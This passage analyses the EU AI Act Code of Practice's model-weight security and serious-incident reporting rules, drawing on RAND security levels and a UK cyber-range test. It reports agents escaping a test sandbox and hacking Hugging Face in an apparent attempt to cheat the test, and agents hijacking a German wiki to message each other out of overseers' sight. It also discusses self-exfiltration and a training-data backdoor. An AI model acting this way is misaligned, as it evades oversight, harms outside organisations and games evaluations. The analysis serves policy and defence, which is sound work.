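Many of a provider's safeguards work only while the model runs on the provider's servers. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk and uses more context when monitoring them. A provider cannot restrict or monitor someone who runs a stolen copy, and that person can train away the model's refusals.

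A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements: enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

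By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

If a model is stolen, the only safeguards that remain are limits on what it can do, such as gaps left by filtering its training data, and further training may remove even those.

### The Security Goal

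A signatory starts by writing a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its security must withstand. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, the Goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats, and other attackers that the signatory should expect. It must also account for the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models, because a more dangerous model is more attractive to steal.

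Samwald and colleagues define non-state external threats as operations that:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- last several months, with a total budget of up to €1 million for the specific operation;
- have major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target.

A well-organised ransomware gang might fit this description. A teenager trying stolen passwords is much weaker, and a large intelligence agency is much stronger.

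Insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who get themselves hired. The definition also covers accidental leaks and hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company (self-exfiltration).

In its Model Report, the company must describe the Goal, its security measures and how they meet the Goal. It must also explain how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

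### The five groups of measures

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security measures in five groups. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, notes in its summary that they cover buildings and staff as well as computers. These measures are a minimum, and a signatory may have to take others because it must meet its Security Goal.

#### General security

The measures in this group protect the company's ordinary network. They include multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, regular software updates, rules on USB sticks and other removable media, and email filters that catch phishing. The company must check each device before it joins the network (802.1X authentication) and must not trust a device merely because it is already on it (zero trust architecture). Guests need a separate network.

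These basics can stop a wide range of attackers. Experts in a workshop and interviews for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, configuration errors and staff who fall for a trick. Such attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes.

#### Stored weights

The second group protects "unreleased" weights, which seems to mean weights that the public cannot download. A model that customers use through an API still has unreleased weights. The company must:

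- keep a secure registry of every device and location that holds a copy, so that it does not leave a forgotten copy unprotected;
- control access to those devices and raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage;
- encrypt weights in transit and in storage as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that isolates them from ordinary software;
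- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain data permanently;
- use confidential computing as appropriate;
- restrict physical access to data centres and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

An attacker can't try every possible 256-bit key, so they would look for the key or a decrypted copy of the weights. Ordinary encryption leaves the weights exposed while the model runs, because the chip has to work with them in decrypted form. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrators should not be able to read. The hardware can also prove which software it is running before it receives the key.

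#### Interfaces to the weights

Researchers and software constantly need to use the model's weights, and a thief could exploit any of their access routes. The company must authorise only the people and software that need access, require multi-factor authentication, and review these authorisations at least every six months. A security team must thoroughly review any software that can reach the weights, unless the company runs automated reviews as strict as those for its other sensitive code. Few people should be able to bypass the hardened interfaces.

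The company must also make it harder to extract weights through these interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, or 1.2 terabytes. An attacker with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in 16 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 20 megabits per second, copying the model takes at least five and a half days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

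The cap need not slow the service, because text uses little bandwidth. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, together they use about 16 megabits per second.

#### Insiders, including the model itself

The company must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access. Staff need training to recognise and report insider threats.

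To reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, the company must run models in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited access to other systems. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but Astra is much better than its predecessor at exploiting the kind of software OpenAI uses internally, so sandboxes that contained earlier models may fail to contain newer ones.

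An insider could also sabotage the model by adding training examples that make it insert security flaws into the code it writes when a particular phrase appears in its input, and behave normally otherwise. The company must check training data for signs of tampering. Encrypting the weights would not prevent this attack, because the attacker does not need to steal them.

#### Testing and detection

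The last group provides assurance that the other measures work. The company must:

- carry out frequent red-teaming of network and physical access, in which testers try to break in;
- pay outsiders who find flaws in its public-facing systems (a bug bounty programme);
- test the integrity of its staff periodically;
- give outsiders a secure way to report security problems;
- install tools on all networks and devices that detect suspicious activity, and have a security team that responds to their alerts.

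Fast detection also matters because signatories have only five days to report a serious breach to the AI Office.

The Code requires regular independent security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company judges for itself. It is stricter about model evaluations, for which the company must normally use outside evaluators and justify any exception.

#### When a company can use alternatives

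Each entry in Appendix 4 has an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access to weights in use, and a specific measure for achieving it. A signatory may replace the measure, for example because of its organisation or digital infrastructure, but must still achieve the objective and justify the alternative in its Model Report.

A company may be unable to run background checks on some staff, because Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts the use of criminal records, and national rules differ. It might instead deny those staff access to the model's weights and require two people to approve every access by anyone else.

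The company can also introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. An early version from the first weeks of training may need little protection, but the security for the finished model has to be ready before training produces a version worth stealing.

### How the Code compares with RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions.

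| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
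| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Code's definition of non-state attackers matches RAND's description of SL3 attackers almost word for word, apart from the currency. The security measures differ more. Appendix 4 includes 802.1X network authentication, which first appears at SL3 in RAND's scheme, and confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, so in that respect it goes further than SL3. But it does not list SL3's two independent layers of security, decoys for intruders, or supply-chain security as strong as the company's own. A signatory that implemented only Appendix 4 could therefore fail to protect against the attackers in its own Security Goal.

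No security level guarantees safety, and RAND's ratings of attacks describe only a single operation. If a company's defences stop 95% of serious operations and 20 groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

#### Are state attackers covered?

The Code does not mention states in its definitions of attackers, but it requires the Security Goal to include "other expected threat actors". A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to claim that it does not expect interest from foreign intelligence services. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop. The Code therefore seems to cover states where the company should expect them, but it does not specify what level of state attack the company must withstand.

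There are good reasons not to require SL4 or SL5, the two highest security levels, from everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, at these levels would probably change how a company operates. It could require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and some of this might be impossible without government help. Weights are easier to protect because they can stay on a few servers, but the trade-off is similar. RAND's experts also disagreed more about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so a detailed legal standard would have rested on uncertain evidence.

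The opposing argument is that the harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on who stole it, and that the most dangerous models attract the most capable thieves. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

The Act requires adequate protection, and what is adequate should depend on what a thief could do with the model. SL3 seems defensible for a model that only just enters the systemic-risk class. It is much harder to defend for a model that its developer rates as critically dangerous in cybersecurity, and the provider of such a model should include at least ordinary state operations among the threats in its Goal. CSET describes the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard of practice, which fits this approach.

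A company that starts planning for SL4 only when a model reaches the relevant risk tier will probably be too late. Secure buildings, special hardware and vetted staff can take years to arrange, while a new model can move up a tier in months.

#### Techniques as well as weights

Recital 115 mentions algorithms, but the detailed protections in Appendix 4 are for weights. General network security also helps protect the company's techniques, but a researcher can still reveal one in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal such techniques and recommend dividing knowledge of them among separate teams, so that few people know everything.

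A stolen technique is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights, since the thief still needs data, chips and engineers to train a model. A rival state may have all three, so the gap in the Code is reasonable if the aim is to stop criminals but less so if the aim is to stop states.

### Two limits for open-weight models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The commitment ends once the model's weights are publicly available for download or the company has securely deleted them. A company that withdraws a model from sale but keeps its weights in an archive must still protect them.

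The main argument for both limits is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equal or better one is free. RAND also sees no value in securing copies of a model that has already been published. The exemption also saves smaller companies the cost of confidential computing and guarded data centres for models that few people would try to steal.

The Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, so it is unclear when a model counts as "inferior". Suppose a company's model is worse than the best open-weight model at programming and reasoning but better at virology. It would be exempt if the comparison used an average score, yet someone who wanted to make a pathogen would have a good reason to steal it. Signatories are expected to interpret the Code's commitments in light of their purpose, so the safer reading is that a model must be inferior in every capability relevant to systemic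 risk to be exempt.

Leaks raise another problem, since the Code does not specify who must make the weights available. If a thief posts a model's weights online, the company's duty to protect them seems to end. Every less capable model would also become exempt, including those of other companies. Ending the duty may be sensible for the leaked weights, because nobody can make them secret again. But these exemptions would be strange if the thief's copy were available only briefly or on an obscure criminal forum.

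A company might publish a model to avoid the cost of securing it. The Code limits this incentive because a signatory must still judge that the model's risks would be acceptable without filters or monitoring.

Models with published weights still need protection against tampering. An attacker who broke into the official download page could replace the model with a version that contained a hidden instruction, and thousands of companies might install it. Article 55(1)(d) has no exception for open-weight models, so a provider should protect the integrity of its downloads even after Commitment 6 no longer applies.

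### What the UK test means for the attacker definition

The Code measures non-state attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that the same number of people with the same budget can now achieve far more than when the Code appeared.

AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its devices. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy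 has no deliberately planted way in.

Each model started with a computer on the network but no login details for the network's Windows systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
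| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

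#### Limits of the test

The result does not mean that anyone with $168 could steal a frontier model. Zorz reports several important caveats:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
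- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The test's goal was also narrower than stealing a model. A thief who controlled an AI company's office computers might still have to reach a separate computing cluster, obtain decrypted weights and send a terabyte or more past the output limits. Appendix 4 requires several defences that the test lacked, most importantly a security team that responds to alerts.

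Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which involves attacks on real systems rather than a simulation like AISI's.

#### How to read "ten professionals" now

At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, the Code's budget of €1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, but criminals would have to get past the model's safeguards or use a different model. If they stole the weights of a model like Astra, they could remove its refusals and use it to attack other AI companies, which could make further thefts easier.

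The Code's attacker is better read as ten professionals with whatever tools such people have at the time, because the definition sets no limit on tools and Measure 6.1 tells companies to consider the capabilities of their models. On this reading, the required level of security rises automatically as AI improves. The definition could also be read as covering only the tools available in July 2025, in which case a gang with a powerful AI model would exceed it and belong under "other expected threat actors". On either reading, a company that should expect AI-assisted attackers has to plan for them.

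The router error makes AISI's test less relevant to outside attackers, whom the Code defines as having no access at the start, and more relevant to insider threats. A model that a company uses for its own programming may already be inside the network, and its cyber safeguards may be weaker than the public version's. For such a model, the most important difference between the test and a well-run company is that the test had no active security team.

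A signatory should probably respond to this evidence before its next annual review, since one of the Code's grounds for an early Framework assessment is that security measures have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Protection is still possible because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But a company may need new tests to show that it meets a Security Goal written in 2025, including attacks by its own best model with the safeguards off.

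### What is known about companies' security

Outsiders can check very little of this security work, because signatories can omit from their public summaries anything that would help an attacker. Doing so is sensible, but it also hides weak security from customers and researchers.

The most direct public estimate is one expert's personal view, given in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, two months before the final Code. The speaker thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4. If this was right, many companies did not yet meet the level that the Code's attacker definition implies, though they may have improved considerably since then.

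Some companies have published their security targets. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include limits on outgoing traffic and two-person approval for access to weights. Anthropic's standard at the time excluded sophisticated insiders, but the Code expects signatories to protect against them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that greatly help cyberattackers and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Both policies predate the Code, and the Frameworks the companies gave the AI Office may be stricter.

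Attackers can steal data without obtaining a model's weights or breaching the developer's own network. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other data about some API customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. No chats or passwords were exposed, but the case illustrates why RAND includes suppliers in its security levels.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. A company can copy some of a model's abilities this way without stealing any weights. Appendix 4 offers little protection against this kind of copying, because each request looks like ordinary use and the text is small enough to pass through any output limit. The provider has to detect suspicious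 accounts instead.

Public reports probably reveal only a fraction of the attacks on AI companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders also often remain undetected for years. A company's statement that it knows of no theft is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the company is good at detecting theft.

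## Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office after discovering it. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a note on the reporting rules, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

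- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Samwald and colleagues divide incidents differently, into four categories that each have their own deadline for a first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | Does the Act's definition include it? |
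|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

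The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers incidents with high-risk AI systems. The Code adds the five-day category for cybersecurity.

### Where the Act and the Code do not match

The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident". Read literally, a cybersecurity breach then counts only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49), so the theft of a model might not count until someone used the stolen copy to cause such harm. That would defeat the purpose of the five-day deadline. Signatories have to read the Code in light of its purpose, so they should report the theft. A company that has not signed could argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission might answer that stealing weights worth many millions of euros is serious harm to property, though the company would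 still have its own copy.

The Act's definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 applies to the provider of a model. The Code avoids this mismatch by covering harm that the model's "involvement" led to. This includes harm involving a model that works exactly as its developer designed it, for example when it writes a program that a criminal then uses in an attack. Under the Act's definition, someone would first have to decide that creating or using the program was an "incident".

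Both texts include harm that a model causes indirectly, and neither limits how indirect the link can be. Suppose a model writes faulty code for a medical pump, an engineer approves it, and a patient later dies. The model contributed to the death, but the engineer could have caught the error. The link would be much weaker if a poisoner had used the same model years earlier to revise for a chemistry exam. A sensible test would be whether the harm would have been much less likely without the model, but the Code doesn't adopt this or any other test. It does lower the standard of proof by requiring a company to report once it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

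Two of the categories have odd boundaries. A cyberattack that cuts off power to a million homes for 12 hours is serious but not irreversible, so the two-day deadline would not apply, although the five-day one probably would. A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights doesn't have to be serious to qualify. A single unlawful rejection of a job applicant could count, and a widely used model might produce thousands of them. The Code reduces the burden somewhat by letting companies give less detail about less severe incidents and combine similar ones that occur close together.

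Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself, but if a serious incident occurs, the final report must include any connected pattern of near misses. Near misses and serious incidents are hardest to tell apart in cybersecurity. An agent that breaks into another company's server, reads nothing important and leaves has still committed a breach, even though it has done little harm.

### What a company reports, and when

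The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The Code sets them in days but uses business days elsewhere, so a careful company would count weekends. The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances".

Signatories must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own monitoring, because they might not learn of incidents otherwise. They must also tell users and the firms that build on their models how to report incidents. Companies need to keep useful records before anything goes wrong, since one that deletes its logs after 30 days may be unable to explain an attack it learns about two months later.

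The first report must contain the following, as far as the company knows it:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- a description of the available material that shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

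The final report must cover all of this and add a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe any patterns connected to the incident that the company found through post-market monitoring.

A company that lacks some of the facts must record what is missing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it must report what it knows at the time and can't wait until it has filled the gaps.

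Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company mostly decides when it has done enough, but it must keep sending updates until then. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The company must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the record, whichever is later.

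On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Since the template is a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), companies that have not signed the Code could presumably use it too.

### A hospital attack with a late discovery

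Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into a hospital group's network in May 2027. The hospitals cannot open their patient records for three days and send some ambulances elsewhere.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The criminals break in | None, because the company does not know |
| 7 May | The company reads about the attack in the news | None, because nothing points to its model |
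| 12 May | Investigators send records that match activity on three of the company's accounts | The five-day period starts |
| 17 May | The company sends its first report | This is the last permitted day |
| 20 May | The hospital group tells the company that a patient died in a diverted ambulance | The incident now also falls into the category for deaths |
| 21 May | The company reports the death | See below |
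| 14 June | It sends an update with the first results of its analysis | Four weeks have passed since the first report |
| 2 July | It finishes repairing its safeguards and reassessing the risks | The incident is resolved |
| 31 August | It sends the final report | This is the last permitted day |

The first report describes the break-in and the loss of access to records. It gives 4 May as the probable start date and notes that the company does not yet know how the criminals got past the model's refusals.

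The deadline for reporting the death is less clear. The Code gives the company ten days from when it became aware of the model's involvement "in the incident". If the incident is the whole attack, the deadline is 22 May, two days after the company learned of the death. If the death is a separate incident, the deadline is 30 May. The earlier date fits the wording better, and the company meets it. If the hospital group had called on 25 May, the earlier deadline would already have passed. The company could hardly be at fault for missing it, since it only has to report what it knows, but it should then have reported the death immediately.

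Hospitals can be critical infrastructure, but the disruption here was not irreversible. If the company had suspected on 12 May that the attackers had permanently destroyed the patient records, it would have had only until 14 May to report the incident.

### Other reports on the same event

A serious incident can also trigger a duty under Article 73 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). If a general-purpose model in a water plant's control system contributed to a mass poisoning, the system's provider might have to report to a national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the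 aims of the Article 73 duty. The guidance does not cover the Article 55 duty, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies with both duties to align their procedures.

Data-protection and cybersecurity laws often set shorter deadlines. The General Data Protection Regulation normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach, though the Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours in November 2025. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. In the hospital example, these duties would fall mainly on the hospital group. Financial firms have their own rules for cyber incidents. Where these overlap with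 Article 73, the Act requires an additional report only for fundamental-rights incidents, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its usual safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities.

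The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. The models ran as agents in an environment without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI believes they were trying to cheat, because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

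#### The missed warnings

In its later technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another through the software service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

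The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

#### The break-in and the disclosures

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, using flaws in the platform and login credentials they had found on the internet. They ran commands on 41 servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

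Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model the system used. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, had informed law enforcement, and was still checking whether the intruder had accessed partners' or customers' data.

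OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. The following day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and published its own disclosure on 21 July.

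OpenAI accepts that some of the earlier signals could have led to a faster response. It says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system knowing what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

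The break-in fits the Code's five-day category, which expressly includes cyberattacks. It fits the Act's definition less well. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which may or may not count as serious harm to property. Any access to personal data might also breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The main dispute is whether Article 2(8), the exclusion for research and testing before release, covers the attack. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market. This argument is strong for the research prototype.

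The case for applying the pre-release testing exclusion is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, agents running that model executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied data from a private dataset. The test version had fewer safeguards than the commercial one, but the Code treats versions with different safeguards as the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was not testing it before release, and the exclusion should not apply to the model's part in the attack.

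Even the prototype might not be exempt. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open whether the two share a pre-training run. If they do, the Commission could use its guidelines to argue that the prototype was a version of a model already on the market.

Article 2(8) also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act. That phrase fits an unintended escape poorly, even if the agent attacks another company in the real world, because the Act uses it for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose.

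OpenAI probably had a duty to report the attack because of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is doubtful that the prototype alone would have created one. It would be strange for the duty to depend on which model entered a particular server. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities take place before release, so this gap in the reporting duty affects the stage at which such escapes are likely. He wants the Commission to clarify the matter through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism, and notes that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

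#### When the report was due

OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, its first report on the attack was due by 25 July.

OpenAI arguably should have filed an earlier report on what had happened inside the company. On 5 July its staff knew that agents had taken control of a service the company ran. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that this was a near miss, because the takeover affected only a research environment and, as far as it knew, nobody outside had come to harm. That reply is reasonable under the current wording, but it also shows how the AI Office can miss a warning when companies don't have to report near misses.

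Another weakness of the awareness rule is that a company slow to connect an attack to its own model gets a later deadline. Hugging Face published its account four days before OpenAI made the connection. Starting the reporting period when a company should have made the connection would remove this advantage, but the AI Office would then have to determine what each team could have worked out and when.

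#### How the Commission learned of the attack

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before their incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

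The officials were better placed to know what the Commission had received, and Benifei may not have known about a private briefing. But the Commission probably had little advance notice, since OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only one day before its public statement. A briefing is also not necessarily a formal report under Article 55. Euractiv's August article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story whose URL indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission is known to have published such a notification or its date.

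Stricter reporting rules could have drawbacks. Laseter, quoted in the Darden School of Business's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed regulation could discourage voluntary disclosure and leave governments less informed about new kinds of failure. To reassure companies, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission could still investigate what the report reveals. However, if disclosure is voluntary, the public hears mainly from companies that are willing to report embarrassing failures.

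### The hijacked German wiki

OpenAI is known to have filed at least one formal incident report, about an event that was stranger and apparently less harmful. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

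A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The takeover happened in the spring, and Reuters found that the company's leadership knew about it weeks before making any public statement.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. Taking over someone else's website might be a cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether it was a *serious* one, since nobody has shown theft or measurable damage. The Next Web notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for misbehaviour without concrete harm. Such events can still be important warnings, because agents that coordinate through an abandoned website may use the same ability to do something much worse, as the agents that exchanged messages inside OpenAI did two months later.

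OpenAI promised to publish its own framework for disclosing these events. The Commission could help by specifying when providers must report a model's unauthorised access to outside systems even if it causes no damage.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October, following the summer's disclosures, the Commission had formally demanded information about the attacks from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). These demands were separate from the broader requests it had sent to model providers in August. The AI Office found the documents that the two companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

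Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. Besides its questions about harder-to-monitor models and changed risk assessments, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices.

The companies' replies are not public, but their earlier statements answer parts of these questions:

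- **Number of incidents.** Anthropic has disclosed attacks on three organisations. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, the four accounts on other services, and a few more accounts that its models entered during other tests.
- **Effects in the EU.** Neither company is known to have published a list of affected EU organisations. The open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain states that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, according to Uuk.
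- **Changes in practice.** OpenAI stopped using the research prototype and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. It is also writing rules for when misbehaviour by a model requires escalation, which might have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

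By early December, both companies had replied to requests for information and the Commission was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear from the spokesperson's statement whether the replies cover all of the November questions.

Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. If it does, the timing of OpenAI's reports would matter less, because the alleged breach would have occurred before the agents attacked anyone.

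## How the Commission checks compliance and what it can do

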